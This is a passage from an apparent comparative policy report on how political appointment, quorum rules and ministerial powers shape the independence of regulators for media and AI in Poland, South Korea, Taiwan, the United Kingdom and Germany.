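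The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, which is assumed if the Senate does not vote within a month. An earlier draft let the prime minister choose the chair from a shortlist, according to comments by the Polish chamber of commerce (KIG, 2024). Appointment by parliament is an improvement, but it requires only a simple majority. Three PiS deputies proposed a three-fifths majority (Sejm, 2026), though their party had not asked for such a rule when it was filling KRRiT. The rule would have forced the coalition to find a candidate whom some of the opposition could accept, but the final law left it out.

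Parliament can remove the chair only for reasons on a closed list, such as a criminal conviction, an illness of more than three months, or a breach of the rules on party membership, outside work and conflicts of interest. Deputies cannot propose removal for breaking those rules, because the motion has to come from the Social Council for Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body. The chair also reports to the Sejm every year but cannot be dismissed over a bad report. On paper this is stronger protection than KRRiT's members have, since they can all lose their seats over a rejected report.

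The commission's dependence on the digital ministry is a bigger weakness. The ministry supplies its offices and staff, and its money comes from the same part of the state budget as the ministry's. The commission must rule on breaches itself, but it may let ministry employees carry out many of its tasks. The law declares those employees independent while they do this work, though they still have careers in the ministry. If the chair dies or loses office, the minister picks which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor.

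PIIT (2025), a chamber of technology companies, doubted that members sent by other offices could act independently of those offices or give the job enough time, and proposed a full-time commission instead. Attendance matters because decisions need a simple majority with at least five members present. If only two of the four outside members attend, the chair and her two deputies can outvote them, but if all four attend, they can outvote the chair and deputies.

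The commission's first chair is Pamela Krzypkowska, a computer scientist who ran the digital ministry's research and innovation department. The Sejm appointed her on 18 September, and the Senate agreed six days later. She promised to be independent of the ministry, according to Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026). Her first priority is the labelling of deepfakes, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). At a public hearing she promised inspections of apps that produce fake nude images and of systems that assess employees' emotions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). All three involve conduct rules. The law required her to call the first meeting by mid-November, so the commission has hardly any record yet.

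### Protection for whoever is there

Krzypkowska's term runs until the autumn of 2031, and Poland holds its next parliamentary election in 2027. If PiS wins, it will face an AI regulator whose chair its opponents chose without its votes and whom it cannot easily dismiss. The coalition has been in the same position with KRRiT since 2023. PiS could fairly complain about how the chair was chosen, but the three-fifths vote its deputies proposed would have weakened that complaint.

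The protection would also be less secure under a PiS government than it has been under the coalition. KRRiT's members kept their seats when the government changed because the president and the parliamentary majority came from opposing sides. Nawrocki's term lasts until 2030, so a PiS majority in 2027 would have a friendly president, as it had in 2005, when it ended nine regulators' terms with a single law. Parliament could abolish the AI commission altogether because it exists only by statute, whereas the constitution requires Poland to have a KRRiT.

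## South Korea: party quotas and deadlock

South Korea's former broadcasting regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), had seats reserved for the opposition, so no election could give one party all five seats. In Poland, by contrast, a party that controls every appointing body can fill the whole council. The Korean design failed because the seats that parliament was supposed to fill stayed empty. From August 2023 the commission never had more than two members, both chosen by President Yoon Suk Yeol. In 2025 a new majority abolished the KCC, and its last member, the chair Lee Jin-sook, lost her job.

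### Five seats and a loose voting rule

The *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission*, translated into English by the state institute KLRI, set out how the commission's five seats were divided. The president formally appointed all five members but freely chose only two, including the chair. The National Assembly recommended the other three, of whom the president's party picked one and the opposition picked two. A full commission therefore gave the government a majority of three votes to two. Members served three years, and the president could dismiss them only on listed grounds, such as long illness or a breach of their legal duties. Party members could not serve.

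Control of the KCC mattered because the commission influenced who ran the public broadcasters. It recommended the directors of KBS, the largest, and appointed the directors of the foundation that owns most of MBC, KBS's main rival. It also renewed broadcasting licences.

The law had two gaps. It required vacancies to be filled "without delay" but set no deadline, and nothing happened if the Assembly recommended nobody or the president ignored a recommendation. The commission also made decisions by a majority of its "incumbent" members, with no minimum attendance, so two votes were enough if only two members were in office, compared with the three a full commission needed.

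### How five became two

In March 2023 the Democratic Party, which opposed Yoon and held a majority in the Assembly, secured a recommendation for Choi Min-hee, one of its former lawmakers. Yoon did not appoint her. His government spent months considering whether her earlier job at an industry association disqualified her, and she withdrew that November. In May, Yoon had also dismissed the KCC's chair, Han Sang-hyuk, whom his predecessor had appointed and whom prosecutors had charged over a licence review. That left three members, as The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Chairman of the Korea Communications Commission Kim Hyo-jae Appointed... Three-Member System* reported. The last two members recommended by the Assembly finished their terms in August, and nobody replaced them.

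Yoon's People Power Party (PPP) says the Democrats withheld recommendations to paralyse the regulator. The Democrats reply that Yoon refused to appoint the person they did recommend and then found it convenient to run the commission with his own two appointees. Both accounts are partly right, because the vacancies suited both sides at different times. Yoon no longer had to face opposition members in meetings, and the Democrats could call every decision illegal.

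The Democrats could also stop the remaining two members from acting. A majority of the Assembly can impeach a KCC chair, which suspends the chair until the Constitutional Court rules, and one member alone could not hold a meeting. Lee Dong-kwan resigned as chair in December 2023 and Kim Hong-il in July 2024, both before the Assembly could vote. Three days after Kim left, Yoon named Lee Jin-sook, a former MBC journalist, to replace him, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon names former journalist as new broadcasting watchdog chief* (2024).

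### Decisions by two people

The two-member commission went beyond routine business. On 7 February 2024 it let the Yujin group take over a 30.95% stake in the news channel YTN from two state-owned companies. The Asia Business Daily reported that on 31 July, about ten hours after their own appointments, Lee and fellow commissioner Kim Tae-gyu chose six directors for MBC's foundation. They recommended seven KBS directors at the same closed meeting.

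People who lost out went to court, with mixed results.

| Decision by two members | Result in court |
|---|---|
| A 15 million won fine on MBC's current affairs programme PD Notebook | Cancelled in October 2024 |
| Approval of YTN's new main shareholder, February 2024 | Unlawful, November 2025; appeal pending |
| Six directors for MBC's foundation, July 2024 | Appointments suspended in August 2024 |
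| A new auditor for KBS, February 2025 | Suspended on appeal in 2025, then ruled lawful in May 2026 |

MBC was fined for citing an interview, damaging to Yoon, that the authorities considered fabricated. The judges who cancelled the fine held that majority rule logically needs at least three people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Cancels Fine Against MBC PD Notebook*. With two members, a single objection blocks a decision. In the YTN case, the court added that the constitution protects broadcasting freedom and that the KCC existed so that members could deliberate and persuade one another, DigitalToday reported. The court said that ideally five members should attend, and at least three must.

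The judges in the KBS auditor case read the same clause literally. Only two members were in office, and the court found it sufficient that both attended and agreed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules KCC's Two-Member Appointment of KBS Auditor "Lawful"*. The wording favours this reading, but the reading makes the party quota optional, because a president can avoid hearing from the opposition by leaving the other seats empty.

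### An impeachment and a tied court

The Assembly impeached Lee on 2 August 2024, two days after she took office. Her suspension lasted 174 days and left Kim Tae-gyu as the only active commissioner, unable to hold a meeting. By the end of the year the licences of 146 channels had expired, including those of KBS and MBC, and the stations kept broadcasting without valid ones.

On 23 January 2025 the Constitutional Court split four to four on removing Lee, and she returned to work because removal required six votes. Four justices took "members in office" to mean those actually serving, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is the Democratic Party Facing an "Impeachment Boomerang"?* The other four held that a five-member body needs at least three members to decide anything. The split followed the justices' political leanings. Lee treated the result as approval of two-member decisions and asked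 the Assembly to recommend the three missing members. A Democratic spokesman called the result regrettable but said the party had to respect it.

The ruling decided whether Lee kept her job, but it left the legal question open because neither reading had a majority. Courts kept reaching opposite conclusions for more than a year. Impeachment was also a sanction regardless of the verdict, as suspension was in the Polish case against KRRiT's chair.

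### Abolition

Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election in June 2025. On 1 July he accepted the resignation that Kim Tae-gyu had submitted in April, which left the KCC's chair, Lee Jin-sook, as its only member.

The Assembly abolished the KCC on 27 September with 176 votes in favour. The PPP boycotted the vote. The law moved the commission's civil servants to a new body but excluded political appointees, so Lee lost her post when the successor opened on 1 October. Her term was due to run until August 2026.

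The Democrats presented the law as a reorganisation. Broadcasting policy had been split between the KCC and the science ministry, and the new commission took over the ministry's work on pay television. The PPP called it the "Lee Jinsook Removal Act", according to The Asia Business Daily's *176 Out of 177 Lawmakers Present Vote in Favor, Bill Passes*. Lee said only the name had changed. She filed a constitutional petition, which the court agreed to review that October (Financial News' *Lee Jin-sook's Constitutional Petition Against 'KMCC Establishment Act' to Be Formally Reviewed* (2025)).

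The merger of functions was real, but it did not require dismissing the chair. The old quota seems to explain her dismissal better. If the Democrats had filled every vacancy under the existing rules, President Lee would have chosen one member and his party another. Lee Jin-sook and two PPP nominees would then have outvoted those two members until August 2026. Hungary's new majority faced the same problem the year after her dismissal and solved it the same way.

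Lee Jin-sook's later career has confirmed her critics' view of her politics, though not that her decisions were unlawful. She entered the Assembly as a PPP member in June 2026. In October the Democratic majority tried to keep her out of the annual audit of the broadcasting regulator because of her former job. The Constitutional Court let her attend but barred her from speaking on matters directly related to herself, according to The Korea Herald's *Constitutional Court allows Rep. Lee Jin-sook to attend parliamentary audit* (2026). The KCC law had kept recent politicians off the commission but did not stop commissioners from going into politics afterwards.

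### The successor

The Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC) has seven seats. The president nominates two members, the ruling party two and the opposition three. At least four members must attend a meeting and a majority decides, according to MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025). Two people can no longer run the regulator, but the four members nominated by the president and the ruling party can meet and decide without anyone from the opposition.

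The new rule also makes it easier to stop the regulator from working. Five of the seven members come through the Assembly, so a president facing a hostile majority there could be left with two nominees and no quorum. The KMCC began in a similar position, even with a friendly majority. It could not meet for its first six months because nobody had filled the parliamentary seats. Four nominees took office on 1 April 2026, two from each side, and one PPP seat was still vacant (DigitalToday (2026)). At its first meeting, on 10 April, the commission considered 150 stations whose licences had expired, renewed 133 and sent the other 17 to hearings.

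YTN has been the best test so far of how the members behave. In August 2026 they discussed whether to cancel the 2024 approval of its new owner. The ruling party's two nominees said the commission could cancel it immediately, while the opposition's two wanted to wait for a final court judgment or the results of investigations. Ryu Shin-hwan, one of the president's nominees, agreed that the procedure had been flawed but urged caution. The chair, Kim Jong-cheol, withdrew because he had once submitted an opinion on the case. The meeting ended without a vote, according to 서 (2026), in *"취소 가능" vs "대법 판결 기다려야"…YTN 최대주주 행정 처분 방미통위 '이견'*. The party nominees split along party lines, but the president's nominees did not automatically give the ruling party's side the votes it needed.

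The commission then began proceedings to cancel the approval. Yujin asked it to wait for the appeal court, which is due to rule on 18 December (박 (2026), in *YTN 최대주주 항소심 12월18일 선고...유진ENT "승인취소 미뤄달라"*).

### Who polices false information and AI

The KMCC gained its newest power on 7 July 2026, when amendments passed by the Democrats' majority to the Information and Communications Network Act took effect. It can now fine people up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000) for repeatedly spreading material that a court has already found false. Courts can also award damages of up to five times the proven loss against large publishers who deliberately spread false or manipulated information to cause harm or make an improper gain. The damages rule covers YouTubers with more than 100,000 subscribers, according to *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules* (Jung, 2026).

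Large platforms must handle complaints about content and publish transparency reports. Park (2026) reported in *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law* that the KMCC named eight such platforms, including Google, Meta, X and the Korean portal Naver, the day after the law took effect.

PPP leaders protested in black masks. Journalists and civil liberties groups object that the law does not clearly define what it prohibits and could discourage reporting on politicians and large companies (Deccan Chronicle (2026), in *Fake News Law Take Effect in South Korea, Journalists Flag Censorship*). The Constitutional Court dismissed one lawyer's complaint on 21 July without considering its merits (홍 (2026), in *헌재, 가짜뉴스법 헌법소원 각하*).

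Requiring a prior court finding is a substantial safeguard because it stops the commission from fining a critic based on its own view of the truth. It protects posts less well, because platforms must act on complaints long before any judgment, and the government's side holds four of the seven seats on the regulator they answer to.

A separate nine-member standards commission judges whether broadcasts are fair and handles unlawful online material, including sexual deepfakes. The president picks three members, the Assembly's speaker three and an Assembly committee three. Judging fairness involves judging viewpoints, and the commission's predecessor was behind the fines on MBC. The members changed in March 2026, but the old disputes continued. At their first meeting, the members rejected Kim Woo-seok for a full-time post. DigitalToday reported that some objected because he had led heavy sanctions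 under Yoon on coverage critical of the government. The 2025 law also lets the Assembly impeach the commission's chair, a power it used against Lee.

The criminal courts and the National Election Commission handle election deepfakes. The election law bans realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. The election commission has the strongest legal protection of these bodies. Under the constitution, the president, the Assembly and the chief justice each choose three of its members for six-year terms. Yoon still sent troops to its offices on the night of martial law.

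The AI Basic Act, a general law on AI in force since 22 January 2026, has the least independent enforcer: the science ministry, whose minister the president can dismiss at any time. Companies must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative AI, label what it produces, and make clear when realistic images, sound or video are artificial. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce the models' risks. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

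These are mostly conduct rules, and none involves judging a chatbot's political answers. Pressure on model behaviour is more likely to come through the KMCC, whose chair promised in March to respond more actively to algorithmic bias and disinformation, according to MLex's *South Korea's KMCC chair outlines user protection, platform accountability agenda* (2026). Both terms are vague enough to cover political complaints about an AI system.

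### Taiwan's missing quorum

Taiwan's National Communications Commission shows that a regulator can deadlock without party quotas. Its law caps any one party at half of the seven seats but reserves no seats for parties. The premier nominates members and the legislature, where the opposition has held a majority since 2024, confirms them. Four members' terms expired in July 2024, and late that year lawmakers stopped letting members stay on until their successors arrived. Three members remained, one short of a quorum, so the commission could no longer hold the meetings at which it decides on licences. The legislature later rejected nominees for the empty seats.

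The opposition Kuomintang had reasons to distrust the commission, which it regarded as a tool of the government. In 2020 the commission had refused to renew the licence of CTi News, a channel friendly to the party. But regulation does not become neutral when the regulator cannot meet, because stations are left with uncertain licences and decisions shift to ministries, where the opposition has no members.

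Korea's old rule let a depleted commission keep acting, so the president benefited from vacancies. Korea's new quorum, like Taiwan's, stops a depleted commission from acting, so a hostile parliament benefits instead. Korea could weaken both incentives with a deadline and a default, like the one for the Senate's consent in Poland's AI law. If the president or the Assembly had not acted within a fixed time, a party's nominee would take office automatically, and a court would decide any objections about eligibility.

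## The United Kingdom: ministers choose Ofcom's leaders

A single minister appoints the chair of Ofcom. The opposition fills no seats and has no vote, so it cannot paralyse the regulator as parties did in South Korea, but it also cannot stop a partisan appointment. Ofcom has still ruled against programmes presented by MPs of the governing party. Custom explains much of that independence, and ministers are now extending Ofcom's remit to more AI services.

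### How ministers fill the post

The Office of Communications Act 2002 lets the Secretary of State appoint the chair and the other non-executive board members, the outsiders who supervise Ofcom's managers. The minister can remove them on listed grounds, but one of these, unfitness for the job, is open to interpretation.

Most of the procedure comes from the Governance Code for Public Appointments, which is government policy, not statute. An advisory panel interviews applicants and tells the minister which of them are "appointable". According to a 2021 letter published by the UK Parliament, ministers are "perfectly entitled" to reject this advice and start again. According to *Paul Dacre a rigged appointment*, by the campaign group Good Law Project, they can also appoint someone the panel has turned down if they first consult the Commissioner for Public Appointments, who monitors the process,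 and then justify the choice in public. A select committee of MPs then questions the minister's preferred candidate and can object, but it has no veto.

### The search of 2021

Boris Johnson's Conservative government opened a competition for Ofcom's chair in February 2021. It reportedly wanted Paul Dacre, a former editor of the Daily Mail and a vocal critic of the BBC, which Ofcom regulates. Prospect's *Ofcom is in trouble. Paul Dacre doesn't have the answers* (2021) blames ministers and their advisers for leaking his name months earlier. The leak put off many serious candidates, and only nine people applied.

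The panel reportedly rejected Dacre. In May the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, asked for a second competition, according to Press Gazette's *Concern over 'lack of clarity' around Ofcom chair process* (2021). Gill (2021), in *Can anyone chair Ofcom?*, cites reports that the first competition had produced nobody acceptable to both the panel and ministers.

Candidates found unappointable in a first competition are normally told not to reapply when it is rerun. Mann (2021) reported in *MPs warn against 'unappointable' Ofcom candidates* that this rerun omitted the warning, and Julian Knight, the Conservative MP who chaired the culture committee, urged the government to rule such candidates out. One member of the new panel was a lobbyist with Conservative links, according to Advanced Television's *Dacre drops out of 'fixed' Ofcom bid* (2021). Dacre withdrew in November.

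According to the UK government's *Chair* (2021), ministers began another competition on 29 November and reopened it to applicants for a week in January 2022, with the senior civil servant Sue Gray chairing the panel. They chose Lord Grade, a Conservative peer and former BBC chairman. Ofcom had gone more than a year without a permanent chair, and no opposition party had caused the delay.

The panel's refusal of Dacre, the prime minister's reported favourite, only delayed the decision, though defenders of the system can say it worked because he never got the job. Ministers could have appointed him over the panel's objection, and probably held back because they would have had to defend that in public. They could also have let him win the rerun, where his bid ended only because he withdrew. The rules made appointing him politically harder, but a government less worried about embarrassment could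 still have done it.

### The choice of 2026

The next appointment was much calmer. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing for the Chair of Ofcom* (2026) reports that 30 people applied, and that the panel interviewed five and found three appointable. Two of the panel's four members were the top civil servants of the technology and culture departments. The Labour government chose Sir Ian Cheshire, a businessman who had chaired the broadcaster Channel 4. Cheshire told MPs that an adviser in the prime minister's office had sounded him out before he applied. The rules allow this, though it gives the government's preferred candidates a head start. He said his only political activity was standing for a local council as a Conservative in 1998, so Labour probably did not choose him for party loyalty.

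The committee endorsed him on 22 May with reservations. It asked ministers to "direct" him to improve his knowledge of online safety law quickly, though "direct" is a strange word to use about the chair of an independent regulator. It also asked for measures of his performance within six months.

Cheshire's four-year term runs until 2030, and the next general election is due by August 2029. The government that wins it will decide whether he gets the second term he hopes for, so he has a reason to care about its opinion of him.

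### Due impartiality and GB News

The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to ensure due impartiality in television and radio news and in other programmes about political controversy or current public policy. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme, so opposing views need not get equal airtime. This is a viewpoint mandate because Ofcom has to judge whether a programme adequately represented other opinions.

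GB News, a channel launched in 2021, has tested that mandate more than any other broadcaster. Its presenters include serving politicians from the Conservatives and Reform UK, the right-wing party that Nigel Farage leads. Ofcom's code bars politicians from working as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless there is an exceptional editorial reason. They may present current affairs programmes, so whether the bar applies depends on whether a programme counts as news or current affairs.

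In March 2024 Ofcom found that five GB News programmes had broken the impartiality rules by using politicians as news presenters (Ofcom, *Politicians acting as news presenters on GB News broke broadcasting rules*, 2024). The politicians were Conservative MPs whose party was in government, and Boris Johnson, an earlier Conservative prime minister, had chosen Ofcom's chair. The ruling is good evidence that Ofcom is independent in practice.

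GB News won a High Court case in February 2025. The court held that a programme cannot legally be both a news programme and a current affairs programme, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Ofcom then consulted on a tighter rule. One broadcaster objected that this would create a "cliff edge", with a breach as soon as any item of current affairs counted as news, according to Press Gazette. ITN, which makes the news for ITV and Channel 4, supported the change. In the end, Ofcom issued guidance, in force since 20 October 2025, on how the duties apply when politicians present programmes that include news.

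### Too lenient or too harsh?

Critics think Ofcom lets GB News break the law. Stewart Purvis, a former Ofcom executive, and Chris Banatvala, its founding director of standards, analysed a week of the channel's evening programmes. They found that 39 of the 42 subjects they counted were news events of that day (Barnett, 2026, *Ofcom and Impartiality*). This is strong evidence that the programmes are in effect news programmes. It is weaker evidence of bias, because a list of subjects does not show what anyone said about them.

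In *GB News seems to have become Reform TV*, Rusbridger (2026), a former editor of the Guardian, asked 20 experienced journalists to check 15 hours of the channel's primetime output against broadcasting law and codes, with two ratings for each programme. He concludes that the research seems to support the charge in his title. Using two ratings makes the results more reliable, but Rusbridger, who organised the exercise, is a critic of the channel. GB News's chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, says that politicians present only current affairs on the channel and that it always includes different political perspectives.

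Barnett, a communications professor, argues that the distinction between news and current affairs is Ofcom's invention and has no basis in law. The High Court's ruling weakens this argument, since the judges treated the two as separate categories. His stronger point is that the 2003 Act's impartiality duty covers political controversy in both kinds of programme. Classifying a programme as current affairs may determine who can present it, but the programme must still be balanced.

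Ofcom's other defence is freedom of expression. Cheshire told MPs in October 2026 that the regulator also has a duty to protect free speech and must strike a balance. Barnett calls the conflict between free speech and impartiality phoney. He cites a 2020 judgment against the Russian channel RT, in which the High Court held that exempting even one programme from due impartiality would severely harm political debate. The judgment allows Ofcom to enforce the rule strictly but does not oblige it to punish every doubtful programme, and after its defeat in 2025 Ofcom has reason to choose its cases carefully. Cheshire made this defence harder to accept at the same hearing by suggesting that two of the critics should set up "a left-wing version of GB News". The impartiality duty applies to each channel separately, so a left-wing channel would not make up for partisanship on GB News.

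Ofcom's permissiveness is unusual. *Politician Presenters* (Painter, 2026), a paper for the think tank Demos, draws on answers from 37 European media regulators.

| Rules on politicians as presenters | Countries |
|---|---|
| Explicit ban on presenting news or current affairs | 8 |
| Substantial limits through general rules, such as impartiality or conflict of interest | 26 |
| No specific rule | 3 |

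Only Iceland and Malta gave examples of serving politicians presenting such programmes on national television. Painter takes no position on whether the criticism of Ofcom is valid, and the comparison is not enough to decide it. Hungary is among the countries with limits, yet its public television served Fidesz for 16 years without having to use politicians as presenters.

Others think Ofcom is too harsh. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *Taming the Hydra* argues that the broadcasting code, enforced neutrality and fines suppress free speech and reduce plurality. It proposes abolishing the code's sections on harm and offence and on impartiality. GB News's court victory showed that Ofcom had gone further than the law allowed in that case. But it is hard to say the channel has been suppressed when it still broadcasts every day, with politicians among its presenters.

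On this evidence, the charge of leniency is the stronger one. Any leniency is more likely to come from Ofcom's caution after losing in court than from the government having captured it, because the main beneficiary is a party that opposes the government.

Labour ministers want a tougher approach. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, has told MPs that the government intends to act, and the government told Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, that ministers were exploring what to do about MPs who also work as presenters. Ministers may be right about the law, but they would be restraining a channel that helps a rival party. PiS's regulators in Poland similarly presented their fine on TVN as a matter of standards. An amendment to the 2003 Act that applied to every broadcaster would be safer than private pressure on Ofcom's chair,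 because parliament would debate it in public and courts would interpret it.

### Grok and the limits of the Online Safety Act

Chatbots are not licensed broadcasters, so no impartiality duty applies to them. The Online Safety Act deals mainly with illegal content and harm to children, so Ofcom has no power to decide whether a chatbot's political answers are balanced. Extending due impartiality to AI would raise the same issues as the GB News dispute, along with the unresolved problem of how to measure political bias in models.

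Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it covers only some of what the chatbot produces. When the chatbot searches the internet, the duties apply to what users find through the search. Images it makes without searching generally fall outside the Act. Ofcom lists two exceptions: pornographic images, which must be behind age checks, and images that people can share with other users of the service.

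During the Grok scandal, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about the deepfakes, some of which showed children, and opened an investigation a week later. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the public would "not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*. This was pressure from a minister, but it was public and concerned the speed of the investigation.

In February Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). This method suits AI because researchers can repeat the same request and record the answers. By October Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X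 Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). On the same day The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

By mid-October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on X's duties over illegal content. Some of the delay comes from the law, which gives X a right to reply before a final ruling. But the delay still harms the people in the images, and it gives ministers an argument for acting themselves.

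### What ministers can now do

The power that ministers took in the Crime and Policing Act to close this gap covers only illegal content and serious crime, but it applies to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, according to *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The consultation on using the power covers image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations in Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. MPs can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them.

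A second power is less well known, and wider in that it can apply to legal content. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State require online services to block or restrict access by children below a chosen age. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* that far-reaching rules could now follow without a new act of parliament. The power is meant to protect children from harm, including harm from content, so a minister could restrict teenagers' access to a chatbot because of what it tells them. Ministers have good reasons to want this for services that encourage self-harm, but "harm" is much more open to interpretation than "illegal".

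The Online Safety Act had already given ministers two ways to steer Ofcom. The Secretary of State can publish a statement of strategic priorities, which Ofcom must take into account, and ministers issued the first in 2025. The Secretary of State can also direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice, the document that tells companies how to meet their duties, but only for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations. These conditions do limit the power, though a minister could interpret "public safety" very broadly.

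### Law and convention

Ofcom's individual decisions have firm legal protection. The statute gives enforcement to Ofcom, so no minister can order it to fine X or clear GB News, and companies can challenge its rulings in court. Convention is the main limit on whom ministers choose to lead Ofcom and on how they use their powers over codes and the scope of the Act. Britain also has no constitution that binds parliament, so a government with an ordinary majority in the Commons could replace Ofcom by statute. It would not need the two-thirds majority that Fidesz and Tisza had in Hungary or the friendly president that PiS needed in Poland.

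Whoever wins the next election will inherit the powers to appoint Ofcom's board and to rewrite online safety law for AI, and may care less about convention. Parliament could reduce that risk by writing the appointments code into law, so that ministers could appoint only people an independent panel had found appointable, and rejected candidates could not enter a rerun. Ministers would still have a real choice, as in 2026, when the list had three names. Under these rules, ministers in 2021 could still have refused the panel's candidates, but they could not have kept the post open for Dacre.

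## Germany: a limit on the state's seats

British ministers refrain from packing Ofcom mainly out of convention. In Germany, the constitutional court has limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on the councils that supervise public broadcasters. The authorities that regulate private broadcasting also have some independence from government. The federal agency that now enforces many of the AI rules has less, because the federal government makes the final decision on who runs it.

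### Why broadcasting keeps its distance

Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of broadcasting. The Federal Constitutional Court reads this as a duty to organise broadcasting so that no government or party can use it for its own ends, a principle German lawyers call *Staatsferne*, or distance from the state. The Nazi propaganda ministry had controlled radio, and after the war the Western Allies set up broadcasters outside government control.

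Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government tested this arrangement in 1960 by founding a television company. None of the federal states, the Länder, would take a share, so the federal government owned all of it (Dörr, 2010, *Der Grundsatz der Staatsferne und die Zusammensetzung der Rundfunkgremien*). Several Länder sued and won. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Panel of 28 February 1961* (1961) also required binding guidelines to guarantee a minimum of balance, objectivity and mutual respect in programmes. Later that year the Länder founded their own national broadcaster, ZDF, by treaty.

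Two internal councils supervise ZDF. The Television Council sets programme guidelines and elects the director general, and the Administrative Council oversees the management and the budget.

### The ZDF judgment

In November 2009 ZDF's Administrative Council, which the conservative CDU/CSU dominated, refused to renew the contract of the broadcaster's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the heads of the Länder governments could not agree on a reform the following March, and that the premier of Rhineland-Palatinate announced he would go to court. Hamburg also brought a case.

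The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) found both councils unconstitutional. Of the Television Council's 77 members, 34 (about 44%) came from governments, parties or local authorities. Major decisions, such as electing the director general, needed three fifths of all members, or 47 votes. The other 43 members could not reach that number alone, so the politicians could block any candidate if they voted together. They also held six of the Administrative Council's 14 seats and could do the same there.

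The court went beyond removing this veto because party politicians can also steer a council through informal blocs, known as "circles of friends", which agree on decisions before the meeting. It required at least two independent members for every member from the state side. The resulting limit of one third also applies to committees, since they often settle a question before the full council votes.

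Under the court's test, a person counts towards the third if they hold political power or compete for an office that brings it. Ministers, members of parliament, mayors and party delegates count. Judges and representatives of universities or chambers of commerce do not, even when they hold public posts, because they don't compete for votes.

The cap would mean little if premiers could choose the other two thirds of the members. Under the old treaty, they picked 16 members directly from fields such as culture and science. The court ended this practice and held that governments may reject a social group's candidate only for specific legal reasons. Leading party officials cannot sit as independent members. The law must protect every member from instructions and from dismissal without an important reason, and the public must be able to learn what the councils discuss.

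Justice Andreas Paulus dissented on government members, wanting none on the Administrative Council and at most one sixth on the Television Council. He pointed out that most regional broadcasters managed without them. All but one member of the Television Council belonged to a circle of friends, he wrote, and he expected the circles to survive the ruling. The majority argued that officials bring one of the many perspectives a council needs. In Grimm and Maier (2014), an interview published two days after the judgment, the former constitutional judge Dieter Grimm argues that the state is also justified in having a limited role in supervising public broadcasters because it creates and finances them.

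Paulus has the better argument on government members. A premier who dislikes an editor has a personal interest in having the editor dismissed, and the Länder could send people from outside government to represent them. But the majority's rule is easy to check, because it only requires counting seats.

The Länder signed a new treaty in June 2015 that cut the state side to the court's maximum, according to the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. Observacom's *Public Media in Germany* notes that the Television Council shrank from 77 members to 60 in January 2016. The state side kept 20 seats. The Ständige Publikumskonferenz (2015), an audience association, sided with Paulus and complained that the draft contained no significant move away from the state. It was right that the Länder had kept every seat they were allowed, but the state side could no longer block a three-fifths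 vote by itself.

### How the media authorities work

Private radio and television have outside regulators. The Länder (states) are responsible for broadcasting, so Germany has 14 media authorities rather than one national one. Berlin and Brandenburg share an authority, and Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein share another. The authorities license private stations and enforce rules on advertising and the protection of minors. A 2020 treaty extended their work online, where they check whether certain news sites follow basic journalistic standards and whether automated accounts on social networks disclose that a program wrote their posts.

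Most authorities have a large assembly, to which churches, trade unions, employers, sports associations and other groups send members. Others have a small council of experts. The authority for Berlin and Brandenburg, mabb, has a council of seven. The Berlin and Brandenburg parliaments each elect three members, and both must agree on the chair. Each election needs two thirds of the votes.

Hungary also had a two-thirds rule, but Fidesz had enough seats to meet it alone. To do the same at mabb, a party would need two thirds of the seats in two parliaments. A two-thirds rule can also leave seats empty, a problem South Korea has had too. In 2024 the far-right AfD won 30 of the 88 seats in Brandenburg's parliament, just over a third, so it can block any election there that requires two thirds.

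The assembly or council usually elects the director, who runs the authority from day to day. In the Saarland, the Land parliament elects the director. An administrative court there conceded that election by a socially mixed body, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, was worth discussing, but saw no obvious breach of the constitution. The court did not discuss the ZDF judgment, which concerned public broadcasters and left open how far the same limits bind their regulators.

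A mixed body can also make a political choice. In 2017 the assembly in Rhineland-Palatinate elected Marc Jan Eumann, a Social Democratic politician who had recently been state secretary for media in North Rhine-Westphalia. His election by the assembly formally met the objection to the Saarland's procedure, but critics objected that nobody had advertised the post.

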